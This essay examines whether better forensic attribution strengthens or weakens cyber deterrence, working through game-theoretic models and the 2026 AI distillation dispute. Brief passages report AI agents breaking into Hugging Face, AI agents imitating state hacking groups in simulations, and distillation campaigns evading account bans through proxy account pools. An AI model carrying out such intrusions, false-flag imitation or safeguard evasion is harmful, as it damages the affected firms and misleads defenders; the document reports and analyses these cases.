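The condition looks too broad as stated. Refining the evidence also shifts punishment from false alarms to real attacks, which can outweigh the effect of concavity. In an invented example, a signal follows 80 of 100 attacks and appears on 20 of 100 occasions without an attack, so suspicion after a signal is 80%. A new marker then proves guilt in 50 of those 80 attacks, and suspicion in the remaining cases with a signal drops to 60%. The table compares two defenders whose chance of punishing rises with suspicion,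 but at a decreasing rate.

| Defender | Chance of punishment at 60%, 80% and 100% suspicion | What attacking adds to the risk of punishment, without the marker | The same, with the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 50%, 80%, 100% | 48 points | 55 points |
| Abrupt | 30%, 95%, 100% | 57 points | 53 points |

The marker strengthens deterrence for the gradual defender and weakens it for the abrupt one. So the risk that better evidence weakens deterrence is greatest when a defender's willingness to punish jumps within a narrow range of suspicion, as it would under a fixed standard of proof. In the smallest game, which is the extreme case, the defender never punishes below 50% suspicion and always punishes above it. The risk is lower for a government that responds to doubtful cases with mild measures and to clearer ones with harsher measures.

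### Employers who gain from knowing less

Baliga and colleagues mention a related earlier result from the economics of employment. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, showed that when a principal, such as an employer, can learn about an agent's performance more easily, its threats can become less credible and the agent's incentives weaker, because the principal finds it harder to commit to not renegotiating. For example, a firm might threaten to dismiss any manager who misses a target. If it knows only that a manager missed the target, it may well carry out the threat. If it can easily find out why, it will discover that some of those managers are capable people who had bad luck, and it will want to keep them. Managers who foresee this have less reason to work hard.

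For both the firm and the United States, information gives the punisher a reason to be lenient afterwards, and the other side foresees it. Both results therefore depend on the punisher's inability to commit in advance to punishing, not on any special feature of cyberattacks. The cases differ in that the firm finds an actual excuse for the poor result, whereas the United States only fails to find proof. The firm also knows whose performance it is judging. Crémer (2010) later found in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* that cutting the flow of information between the two sides can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what it knows.

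Cowen and Glazer's *More monitoring can induce less effort* (1996) studies pay schemes in which pay drops sharply once observed shirking passes a critical level. Under such a scheme, workers may shirk more as the employer learns more about them, and a scheme that ignores some of the information may be best. In roughly the same way, a careful driver keeps well below the limit if a speed camera is inaccurate, but can drive right up to it if the camera is exact. The sharp drop in pay resembles the defender's abrupt jump in willingness to punish.

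Zhu (2019), in *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?*, obtained the most drastic result. In his initial model, an employer privately observes occasional bad news about a worker, and the best contract gets the worker to make an effort. When he adds a continuous stream of noisy information about the worker's effort, the employer knows strictly more, but the worker makes no effort at all under the best contract. This would not happen if the employer could commit to ignoring the new stream. But the employer would be tempted to use it to get more effort out of the worker, and a worker who foresees this demands a contract that leaves the employer no power to punish.

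In Zhu's model, a large amount of weak extra information causes the backfire, rather than a conclusive marker, so too much certainty can't be the general explanation for such backfires. Both models include an actor that can't help using what it knows.

Findings in this literature are mixed, though. Zhu points out that Holmström in 1979 and Kandori in 1992 found that better monitoring helps in models where both sides can see its results. Other economists also found that improving private monitoring never hurts, and Zhu attributes the difference from his result to his stricter definition of which promises an employer can credibly make. Readers who find that definition too strict have less reason to accept the collapse.

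Better information about the defender can also weaken deterrence. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) studies a monopolist that tries to deter competitors by building a reputation for fighting them. When public news about the monopolist becomes very informative, competitors quickly learn whether it is the fighting type, and an ordinary monopolist that was only bluffing is worse off. In some cases, though, a more informative signal turns partial deterrence into full deterrence. This is only a parallel to forensic attribution, because the news is about the defender's character, not the culprit's identity.

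### Whether the defender is worse off overall

Better evidence can leave the defender better off even when it makes attacks more likely, because more accurate punishment is a gain in itself. If better evidence also reduces attacks, the defender benefits from both effects. If it increases them, whether the gain in accuracy outweighs the additional attacks depends on how much harm an attack does.

In the snippet example one can work out where the balance lies. Let K be the harm from an attack, measured in units of the extra cost of punishing an innocent party. Punishing the guilty is worth half a unit. The defender is indifferent about punishing ambiguous alarms, so on average they bring it neither gain nor loss. Its expected loss per opportunity is therefore

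- without the snippet: K ÷ 4
- with the snippet: (K − 1/8) ÷ 3, because a quarter of attacks now bring a certain half-unit gain from punishment

The two are equal when K is 1/2. If an attack does more harm than that, the snippet leaves the defender worse off. Baliga and colleagues say only that the harm must be "sufficiently large", but their model already assumes that the defender would rather avoid an attack than suffer and punish it. This means that K is greater than 1/2, so in this example the snippet always leaves the defender worse off. If an attack does two units of harm, four times what punishing the culprit is worth, the snippet raises the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.625 units per opportunity.

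## How evidence about one actor changes what the others do

In the snippet game there is a single suspect, so the only doubt is whether an attack took place. Most defenders face several possible attackers, so evidence about one also changes how guilty the others look. After any alarm, the probabilities that each actor attacked and that the alarm was false add up to 100%, so when one actor looks guiltier, another actor's guilt or a false alarm must look less likely. Baliga and colleagues build much of their article on this point. In one of their examples, Iran gets better at detecting attacks, and as a result its two adversaries attack at every opportunity.

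### How suspects share the blame

Suppose A and B each attack a government's networks 100 times, and the traces look the same whoever did it. After any attack, each is 50% likely to be guilty. Now A doubles its attacks to 200. The next attack is 67% likely to be A's and 33% likely to be B's, even though neither B's behavior nor the quality of the forensic evidence has changed. If the government punishes an actor only when it is at least 50% likely to be guilty, B can now attack without being punished, so it attacks more.

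Economists call such actions strategic complements, meaning that the more one actor does, the more the others want to do. A and B need not be allies, and neither gains directly from the other's attacks. They affect each other only through the government's reasoning about who is to blame. Baliga and colleagues prove that if any one attacker comes to gain more from attacking, no attacker attacks less often and the total probability of an attack does not fall.

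When A attacks more, B's own attack adds less to B's risk of punishment, so B has less reason to hold back. B's total risk may still go up, because there are more alarms and the government will blame B for some of them by mistake. But B runs that risk whether or not it attacks, so it doesn't deter B from attacking.

The same mechanism narrows the differences in how often different actors attack. Suppose A gains far more from attacks than B, and the evidence is equally good against both. If the government assumed every attack came from A, B could attack freely, and would do so until it looked suspicious too. Because A is the more likely suspect, it faces more punishment per attack and attacks only when the gain is unusually large. A still attacks more often than B, but the gap is smaller than their gains alone would suggest.

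### Why the spiral stops

If A's attacks encourage B and B's encourage A, we might expect the game to have two possible outcomes, one quiet and one violent, as models of crime often do. For example, police who can pursue 100 cases catch everyone when there are 100 offenders, but only half of them when there are 200. Punishment is therefore likely when crime is low and unlikely when it is high, so either crime rate can sustain itself. *Preventing Crime Waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2010) finds that several equilibria arise naturally when the resources for enforcement are fixed in advance. *Multiple Equilibria and Equilibrium Selection in the Crime Commission Game* (Baker and Miceli, 2024) finds that they are also possible when a tight budget makes it doubtful that enforcers will carry out their threats.

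Baliga and colleagues prove that their game has only one equilibrium. Suspicion of each actor depends on how often it attacks relative to the others, so more attacks overall don't necessarily make each actor less suspect. If A and B both go from 100 attacks to 200, each is still 50% likely to be behind the next one. If there are also 50 false alarms, the probability that each is behind an apparent attack rises from 40% to 44%. An attacker can become less suspect when another becomes relatively more active, but attackers can't all become less suspect at once by attacking more.

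The proof that the game has only one equilibrium is by contradiction. Suppose it had two, and take the attacker whose attack probability rises by the largest proportion from the first to the second. Its share of the blame is at least as large after every signal, so the defender punishes it at least as often. But an attacker that expects at least as much punishment doesn't attack more, so its probability can't have risen.

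The result requires that the defender never punish when it has noticed nothing. Otherwise, even the smallest game has a second equilibrium, as the first section showed. Baliga and colleagues note that the game again has several equilibria if many attackers can imitate one another, because imitators do better when they all pose as the same culprit.

### Iran notices more attacks and deters none

In the invented example, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. On any occasion, it is equally likely that Israel has an opportunity to attack, that Saudi Arabia does, or that neither does. There are no false alarms, so Iran is unsure only about who attacked. Iran punishes an actor when it is more than 75% sure that the actor attacked.

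| | Looks Israeli | Looks Saudi | Goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli attack, at first | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Israeli attack, after Iran improves its detection | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Saudi attack, throughout | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In 80% of its opportunities to attack, Israel's gain equals the penalty, and in the rest it is half the penalty. In half of its opportunities, Saudi Arabia's gain equals the penalty, and in the others it is a quarter of the penalty.

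At first, Iran punishes whichever country the signs point to. Attacking raises Israel's risk of punishment by 67 percentage points, so Israel attacks only when its gain is high, which is 80% of the time. Attacking raises Saudi Arabia's risk by 33 points. That is enough to deter it when its gain is a quarter of the penalty, so it attacks 50% of the time.

Over 900 occasions, Israel and Saudi Arabia each have 300 opportunities to attack. Israel attacks 240 times and Saudi Arabia 150 times. Signs pointing to Israel appear after 160 Israeli attacks and 50 Saudi ones, so Israel is the attacker in 76% of those cases, just above Iran's threshold. Signs pointing to Saudi Arabia appear 50 times, always after Saudi attacks.

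Then Iran learns to notice the third of Israeli attacks that it used to miss, but these attacks look Saudi. The consequences follow in order:

1. If nobody changed their behaviour, signs pointing to Saudi Arabia would appear 130 times, after 50 Saudi attacks and 80 Israeli ones. Suspicion of Saudi Arabia drops from 100% to 38%, and suspicion of Israel in these cases is 62%. Neither reaches 75%, so Iran stops punishing anyone on this evidence.
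2. Iran never punished Saudi Arabia on any other evidence. Saudi Arabia now has nothing to fear and attacks at all 300 opportunities. Of these attacks, 100 look Israeli, up from 50.
3. Signs pointing to Israel now appear after 160 Israeli attacks and 100 Saudi ones. Suspicion of Israel falls from 76% to 62%, and Iran stops punishing Israel as well.
4. Israel attacks at all 300 of its opportunities. That raises suspicion of Israel when the signs point to it, but only to 67%, so Iran still doesn't punish.

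Israel's attack probability has risen from 80% to 100%, and Saudi Arabia's from 50% to 100%. Iran now notices 83% of attacks instead of 67%, but punishes none of them. The damage to deterrence starts with Saudi Arabia, even though Iran's ability to notice and identify Saudi attacks has not changed.

The collapse is so complete partly because suspicion of Israel starts only one point above the threshold and each country's gain can take only two values, which makes behaviour change in jumps.

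### The same detection with the right name

In a variant that is not in the article, the newly noticed Israeli attacks look Israeli. The variant also sets Israel's high gain at 0.9 of the penalty instead of 1, because an attacker whose gain exactly equals the penalty is indifferent to attacking when punishment is certain. Lowering the gain doesn't affect the results above.

If Israel kept attacking 240 times, signs pointing to Israel would appear after all 240 attacks and after 50 Saudi ones. Iran's suspicion of Israel would be 83%, and it would punish Israel every time. The penalty would exceed the gain from attacking, so Israel would cut back. It wouldn't stop altogether, because then every sign pointing to Israel would come from a Saudi attack, Iran would ignore them all, and Israel could attack unpunished. Israel settles at 150 attacks, which, with the 50 Saudi ones, puts suspicion at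 75%, the level at which Iran is indifferent between punishing and not punishing. Israel's attack probability falls from 80% to 50%, and Iran punishes Israel 90% of the times that signs point to it. Saudi Arabia faces the same risk as before and stays at 50%.

So the 80 extra detections, at the old rate of attack, lead to 300 attacks per 900 occasions if Iran attributes them to the right attacker and 600 if it attributes them to the wrong one. Without those detections, there would be 390. The next table covers the cases in between.

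| Newly noticed Israeli attacks that look Israeli | Israel's attack probability | Saudi Arabia's attack probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 100% | 100% |
| Three quarters | 55% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

The turning point is at 70%. Above it, Iran does better than it did with the old detection rate, and below it, Iran does much worse. The change would be more gradual if gains varied smoothly, but the example shows that new detections don't all have to be right, and that getting half of them right may not be nearly enough.

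### Two rules for new detections

Baliga and colleagues derive two general rules from one theorem. Imagine that some of A's attacks stop producing one signal and start producing another, and that nothing else changes. Suppose too that the defender never punishes A on the old signal and never punishes anyone except A on the new one. Then no attacker gains from the change:

- On the old signal, A has lost nothing, because the defender wasn't punishing it there. The other suspects look guiltier, because A's attacks no longer mix with theirs.
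- On the new signal, A looks guiltier. The others look less guilty, but the defender wasn't punishing them there anyway.

If every actor kept attacking at the old rate, attacking would therefore be at least as risky for each of them as before. If this leads one actor to attack less, the others come under more suspicion when an attack occurs, which deters them as well, so no actor becomes more likely to attack.

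The "business as usual" signal can be treated as either the old signal or the new one, because the defender never punishes anybody after it. Treating it as the old signal gives the previous section's rule that exposing unnoticed attacks is safe if the new signs never lead the defender to punish the wrong actor. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with Stuxnet. If the worm had revealed a technical feature found only in American cyberattacks, Iran would have gained by getting better at detecting that feature. The United States would have had more reason to hold back, and Iran's other adversaries would have had fewer American attacks to hide among.

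The rule gives a sufficient condition, so better detection can still help when the condition isn't met. In the table above, Iran gains even though a quarter of the newly detected Israeli attacks appear to be from Saudi Arabia.

When the new signal is "business as usual," it follows that a defender who notices some of A's attacks, but never punishes A when it sees the signs they leave, would deter at least as well by missing those attacks. Reversing the change that hurt Iran is an example. Once every attack goes unpunished, Iran could bring Israel's chance of attacking back down from 100% to 80%, and Saudi Arabia's from 100% to 50%, by losing its ability to notice the Israeli attacks that look Saudi.

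Misidentified attacks can protect the actor they appear to come from as well as the actor that made them. In the variant where Iran notices every Israeli attack and names it correctly, Israel attacks only because a third of Saudi attacks look Israeli too. By the same method of calculation, if Iran missed those Saudi attacks, it would know that any attack that looked Israeli was Israeli. Iran would punish every one, and Israel would stop attacking. Saudi Arabia would still attack 50% of the time, but total attacks would halve, from 300 to 150, even though Iran noticed a smaller share of Saudi attacks.

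Baliga and colleagues apply the rule to Solar Sunrise, the 1998 intrusions that first looked Iraqi but turned out to be the work of teenagers. They argue that if this mistake made the United States reluctant to respond to real Iraqi attacks, it would have been better off unable to detect independent hackers at all. The hackers would be no bolder, since the threat of military retaliation wasn't restraining them, and an Iraqi attack would be easier to recognise.

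The rule goes too far as practical advice. In the model, the defender uses an alarm only to decide whether to punish. A real victim that notices an intrusion can also fix the vulnerability, find out what was taken and keep investigating. In Solar Sunrise, investigators had identified the right people within three weeks. The model doesn't allow for an alarm that is ambiguous at first but resolved weeks later. The rule is more applicable where the attacker is likely to remain unknown and the victim can do little to repair the damage.

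A victim can detect an attack without being able to identify who is responsible. In 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the responsible firm from the attack traffic, and the attribution emerged only when two investigations connected.

### Does clear evidence against one actor embolden the others?

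A popular version of the argument is that when a defender suspects one culprit, everyone else feels free to attack. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky warns that if a country always goes after Russia and China first, North Korea and Iran can attack with "impunity". Baliga told Kellogg Insight that if signs point to Russia, China or even France can hack the United States and Americans will think it was probably Russia. A reader could easily conclude from these remarks that strong evidence against one actor is dangerous because it clears the others.

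In the model, evidence that settles some cases against A raises suspicion of B in the remaining ambiguous cases. Suppose that out of 100 ambiguous alarms, 50 come from A's attacks, 30 from B's, and 20 are false. Analysts then discover a marker that identifies A in 20 of its 50 attacks. Of the 80 alarms that are still ambiguous, 30 come from A, 30 from B, and 20 are false. Because the marker's absence makes A a less likely culprit, suspicion of A in these cases falls from 50% to 38%, and suspicion of B rises from 30% to 38%.

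A may respond by attacking more, as North Korea did after the discovery of the snippet, but this can restore at most the cover B had before. If ambiguous alarms included as many of A's attacks as before, the defender would suspect A just as strongly after those alarms and would also punish A whenever the marker appeared. A would have no reason to attack more often than that. So B is never less suspect than it was before the discovery, and it attacks no more than it did. This argument is not in the article. It assumes two suspects, one kind of ambiguous alarm, and a defender that always punishes A when the marker appears.

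Other actors gain in two situations. In one, which is Saudi Arabia's situation in the example, the defender starts to notice attacks by A that resemble B's. The evidence against A is poor, and B benefits because signs that used to identify B reliably no longer do.

The other is a rise in A's own inclination to attack. Suppose that Saudi Arabia's gain in the Iranian example always equalled the penalty, instead of half the time. It would attack at every opportunity, a third of its attacks would look Israeli, and suspicion of Israel would no longer reach 75%. Israel's attack probability would rise from 80% to 100% with no change in Iran's evidence (again a calculation from the article's numbers). Baliga's remark about Russia fits this case if the signs persuade Americans that Russia has become more active in general. But the formal model doesn't include such learning, because everyone in it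 already knows how often each attacker's gains are large, so catching Russia once doesn't make it a likelier culprit next time. In practice an exposed attack probably both removes one case from the unsolved ones and raises the estimate of how often that culprit attacks, and only the second effect helps the others.

Attackers do try to shift blame onto others. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues argue that North Korea's record helped make Russia more aggressive. The attack shows that Russia wanted someone else blamed, but not that it would have held back without a suitable scapegoat. Such false flags may become easier to stage, since Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthetic APTs* that AI agents in simulated networks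 imitated known state hacking groups closely enough to pass for them.

### Punishing the usual suspects

The US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy focused on states that could pose strategic threats, "particularly China and Russia". In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, published in The National Interest, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky object that this focus encourages other actors to attack, and that those attacks create new opportunities for China and Russia by making them less suspect. They argue that when attribution is uncertain, a government that becomes worse at deterring one adversary becomes worse at deterring them all.

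Whether they are right about the 2018 strategy depends on what a focus on China and Russia involves. They also find that a defender that becomes readier to punish, even if only toward one actor, faces fewer attacks from everyone. If Washington punished China at a lower level of suspicion and treated everyone else as before, China would attack less, so the others would look more suspect and attack less too. The focus emboldens North Korea and Iran only if it makes Washington less ready to punish them, for instance because analysts stop looking for other culprits or because officials blame Beijing regardless of the evidence. MIT News describes a similar case, in which singling out one of several firms polluting a river can encourage the rest to continue.

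Concentrating on one offender can be the best policy when the offenders are known. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, considers an enforcer that can punish only one of two people, Al and Bob, and announces that it will punish Al if both break the rule. Al therefore complies, which leaves Bob as the only possible target, so Bob complies too. A ranked list works for larger groups too, because nobody wants to be the first to break the rule. But the policy backfires if the enforcer can't tell who broke the rule. If it noticed a violation and blamed Al by default, Bob could break the rule freely, and Al would have no reason to comply because he would be punished either way.

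Open scrutiny of one group can also make people who aren't under suspicion more likely to break the rules. In an experiment reported in *Reverse Deterrence in Racial Profiling* (Hackney and Glaser, 2013), white participants cheated more on a test when the administrator conspicuously singled out two Black people for scrutiny, and total cheating rose.

Baliga and colleagues recommend directing extra threats at the most deterrable adversaries rather than the most aggressive. An adversary is deterrable if its attacks are easy to trace, perhaps because its technology is limited or because nobody tries to imitate it. It is also deterrable if a little more punishment would change its mind, perhaps because its own networks are vulnerable or its domestic politics make reprisals costly. Threatening an adversary that is nearly indifferent about attacking prevents some of its attacks and makes it harder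 for others to have theirs blamed on it, whereas threats have no effect on an actor that will attack regardless. On this reasoning, the United States might reduce Chinese hacking more by deterring a smaller country than by threatening China again.

The recommendation comes from a version of the model in which the defender can commit to a punishment rule in advance. The link between attackers is weaker in that version. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others don't always follow, because the defender may choose to threaten them with heavier punishment to offset the cover that attacker gives them.

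## The case that punishment, not evidence, is what is missing

Baliga and colleagues advise a government to direct its threats at the adversary whom slightly more punishment would deter. Their model assumes that the government will want to punish once it is sure enough of the culprit. Other writers think deterrence usually fails at this step. They argue that victims often know well enough who attacked them but do little about it because they lack the will to punish or a suitable way to do so. If these writers are right, sharper evidence does little to strengthen or weaken deterrence.

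### Known culprits and weak responses

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) opens with two cases of this kind. Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, and Syria did not at first acknowledge the attack. China halted exports of rare earths, which Japanese electronics makers need, to make Japan release a fishing-boat captain. Japan did not accuse China directly. Both victims could easily tell who was responsible, but neither had a good way to hit back.

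The same happens with computer intrusions. Sources in or close to the US government say it is excellent at tracing intrusions to their origin, down to a neighbourhood in a Chinese city. Yet the United States reacted with restraint after Chinese hackers took personal information on 21.5 million federal employees. When North Korean hackers leaked confidential emails from Sony Pictures in 2014, Washington blamed the North Korean government but imposed largely symbolic sanctions, partly because North Korea had no comparable target. However, outside experts doubted the attribution until the FBI released more evidence, so Sony is not a pure case of a known culprit.

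If we ignore false alarms, the chance that an attack is punished is the chance that the victim identifies the culprit times the chance that it punishes a culprit it has identified. If these are 90% and 20%, an attacker is punished 18% of the time. Perfect forensics would raise that only to 20%, while doubling the willingness to punish would raise it to 36%. If the gain from attacking is a third of the penalty, as in the smallest game, only the second change deters. If the two starting figures were swapped, doubling the chance of identification would deter, but making punishment certain would not. The third view is therefore a claim that the willingness to punish is the smaller number, which may be true in some conflicts and not in others.

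This view also fits the model of Baliga and colleagues, in which the defender gains y from punishing the guilty party and punishes when suspicion exceeds 1 − y. They treat y as positive. But punishing a powerful state can do the defender more harm than good, through retaliation or lost trade, even when the state is certainly guilty. Then y is negative, the threshold is above 100%, and no amount of evidence leads to punishment.

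### The Blame Game

Edwards, Furnas, Stephanie Forrest and Robert Axelrod, a mix of computer scientists and political scientists, built a model around this problem and called it the blame game. It has two players and two moves:

1. The attacker decides whether to attack. If it does, it gains G and the victim suffers a loss.
2. The victim decides whether to blame the attacker. "Blame" covers anything from public exposure to a counterattack.

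An attacker that is vulnerable to blame loses an amount l when blamed, and the victim gains g. If the attacker is invulnerable, it loses nothing and the victim is worse off for having tried. Edwards and colleagues list several reasons why an attacker might be invulnerable. Its attack may be too sophisticated to trace definitively. The victim may not want to legitimise a kind of attack by using it in response. Or there may be nothing comparable to take in return. For example, American industrial secrets are valuable to China or North Korea, but theirs may not always be valuable to the United States.

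A knowledgeable victim can tell whether the attacker is vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it. This takes more than forensics, because the victim must not only attribute the attack convincingly but also understand the attacker's technical abilities and political position. A victim that is not knowledgeable can only estimate the chance that the attacker is vulnerable, as v. The attacker cannot see which type of victim it faces, and estimates the chance that the victim is knowledgeable as k.

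Apart from the damage of the attack itself, the victim's payoffs are these:

| | Knowledgeable victim | Victim that is not knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|
| Blames a vulnerable attacker | Gains g | Gains g |
| Blames an invulnerable attacker | Loses c | Loses C |
| Does nothing | Loses N | Loses n |

N is at least as large as n, because the public is less forgiving of a government that knows the culprit and does nothing. C is at least as large as c, because an accusation backed by little evidence does more damage to the accuser's reputation.

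A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker. It blames an invulnerable one only if N, its loss from the outcry over doing nothing, is greater than c, its loss from an accusation that achieves nothing. Otherwise, tolerating the attack is rational, which is how Edwards and colleagues explain Syria's silence. They attribute the American accusation against Russia in 2016, over the theft and release of Democratic Party emails, to a growing N. Public pressure made silence more damaging, so Washington named Russia even though President Obama doubted that shaming would work on Moscow.

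A victim that is not knowledgeable has to go by its estimate v. Blaming brings it v × g − (1 − v) × C on average, and doing nothing brings −n, so it prefers to blame when

v > (C − n) ÷ (g + C)

With invented values of 2 for g, 6 for C and 2 for n, the threshold is 50%. If public anger doubles n to 4, the threshold falls to 25%, although the victim has learned nothing new. (The article's closing checklist gives this threshold in different symbols, which do not follow from the payoffs and are probably a slip.) The formula resembles the punishment threshold of Baliga and colleagues, but it concerns a different doubt. Their defender is unsure whether the suspect did it, and this victim is also unsure whether blame would hurt the suspect.

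An invulnerable attacker always attacks. A vulnerable attacker that expects to be blamed attacks only if its gain, G, is greater than its loss from being blamed, l. If only a knowledgeable victim would be sure enough to blame the attacker, and the chance that the victim is knowledgeable is k, the attacker expects to lose k × l, so it attacks when k is below G ÷ l.

### What better attribution would change

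Edwards and colleagues conclude that it is "rarely beneficial" for a victim to improve its own attribution. If the attacker is invulnerable, better attribution does not change its best choice. If the attacker is vulnerable, they write, more confidence makes retaliation more certain but does not help to deter future attacks. In their view, the only effective ways to deter are to reduce what the attacker gains or increase what it loses when blamed.

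The second half of that reasoning is too strong by their own theorems. Take a vulnerable attacker whose gain is 30 and whose loss from blame is 100, facing a victim that would not dare to blame on a guess. If the attacker puts the chance that the victim is knowledgeable at 20%, attacking is worth 30 − 20 = 10, and it attacks. If better forensics raise that estimate to 40%, attacking is worth 30 − 40 = −10, and it holds back. This is the standard argument for attribution again. Worked through case by case, the model gives a narrower result:

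| Attacker | Effect of better attribution on attacks |
|---|---|
| Blame cannot hurt it | None, because it attacks anyway |
| Blame hurts it less than it gains | None, because it attacks anyway |
| Blame hurts it more than it gains, and it already expects blame | None, because it already holds back |
| Blame hurts it more than it gains, but it doubts that the victim knows enough | Stops the attacks once k exceeds G ÷ l |

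Edwards and colleagues accept something like the last row for pairs of rivals. A state that cannot judge its rival, and doubts that blame would hurt it, is likely to become a victim, so it may decide to strike first. They find that improving attribution on both sides could make peace more stable.

A bigger weakness is that nobody can observe vulnerability in advance. The article treats Chinese economic espionage as a possible case of invulnerability, since American indictments may have had little effect on the people indicted or on their government. But it also offers a documented fall in that espionage as a possible sign that China was vulnerable to exposure. If we judge vulnerability by what the attacker later did, we can't use it to predict what the attacker will do. Stuxnet is a doubtful example too. Edwards and colleagues suggest that Iran may have kept quiet because it thought blame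 would not hurt the attackers, but Iran didn't know until 2010 that it had been attacked.

The Blame Game also cannot settle the dispute between the first two views. In its model, the victim's suspicion does not depend on how often the attacker strikes, so a missing clue can't make an attacker bolder the way it does in the snippet example. The model does add a question to ask before spending on forensics: would anything the victim is prepared to do hurt the suspect?

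### Political resolve

Siebens and colleagues, whose recommendations for shared standards of evidence came up earlier, put the weight on will. Effective deterrence in cyberspace, they write, "is not primarily a technological challenge" but a question of political resolve. They give several reasons why governments hold back:

- Penalties severe enough to matter are costly, and policymakers often judge that deterrence isn't worth the price.
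- Most governments spy on one another and do not want equally harsh penalties for their own espionage.
- A cyberattack competes with other interests. In Southeast Asia, for example, states may prefer quiet diplomacy to a public accusation.
- Governments keep their red lines vague, which invites adversaries to probe until something provokes a response.

As evidence, Siebens and colleagues note that the United States has sanctioned hundreds of people and organisations over malicious cyber activity since 2015, and that public attributions have surged. Yet they write that the countries named "do not appear to have meaningfully curtailed their actions". They base this judgement on interviews and closed meetings, and don't count attacks before and after each attribution, so they can't rule out that the named countries would otherwise have done more. They also think public attributions may strengthen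 norms over time.

They also observe that the most severe attacks are rare while lesser ones are constant, perhaps because attackers expect consequences only for the severe ones. If so, this pattern is the best support in their report for the third view, since the same tracing methods work for both. But severe attacks are also harder to carry out, and victims probably investigate them more thoroughly.

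They still call attribution essential and describe accountability as nearly impossible without it. They note that developing countries often depend on foreign companies or intelligence services to learn who attacked them. Even when the hacker is known, it can be hard to tell whether a state gave the orders. A government has to know who attacked it before it can show resolve against the attacker.

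### A dispute over copied models

In 2026 this argument was tested by a dispute between American and Chinese AI companies over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the method is not illegal. The American companies object to competitors distilling their models without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China.

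The defender here is two parties. The AI company sees the traffic and can identify the customer, but the penalty it can impose itself is closing the account. The US government can impose serious penalties but depends largely on the companies for evidence.

The accusations began in earnest on 12 February. OpenAI wrote to a US House committee that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to replicate the reasoning of its Gemini model in languages other than English.

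Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, named three Chinese laboratories and counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

Anthropic first separated distillation from ordinary use by its pattern: huge volumes of near-identical prompts, spread over coordinated accounts and aimed at a few valuable skills. It then tied the accounts to laboratories through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure, in some cases with confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. The details differ by laboratory:

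- **DeepSeek:** accounts shared payment methods and timing, and request data led to specific researchers.
- **Moonshot:** request data matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **MiniMax:** the timing matched the company's public product plans. Anthropic caught this campaign while it was still running. When it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

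This is better evidence than most victims of intrusions have, because the supposed attacker has to log in and send requests. Anthropic claimed "high confidence" in each attribution, but it did not publish the underlying records. It also has a commercial interest, and it used the post to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

The only penalty it attached to the naming was closing accounts, which was weak because the laboratories bought access through proxy services. These services resell access from large pools of accounts and replace each banned account with a new one. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

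In April the White House also accused China of stealing the intellectual property of American AI laboratories on an industrial scale, and a memo called the alleged distillation "unacceptable", according to Fortune (2026).

The next campaign was larger. On 10 June Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that, according to the letter, operators affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba and its AI laboratory Qwen had made more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

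On 8 September the US government itself accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of running distillation campaigns against US AI companies. The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), and wrote that the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns. However, they directed all their recommendations at AI companies, which they advised to detect suspicious use, quietly degrade the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share what they learn with one another.

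### The penalties that followed

Washington's main tool was the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts exports of American goods and technology to the firms on it. An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek in 2025, but the department did not publish the listing, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2026). By June 2026 the department had not updated the list since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the updates had stopped because the Trump administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

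A committee had judged the firm a security risk and chosen the penalty, but the government still held back. This is the clearest evidence for the third view in this affair. But TVB News' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) lists support for the military and the supply of drone parts among the accusations against the firms awaiting listing, so the committee's approval doesn't show that it found the evidence of distillation convincing.

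The law was a second obstacle. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told Fortune that asking a model questions over the internet does not count as exporting the model. Existing export controls therefore did not cover the conduct in dispute.

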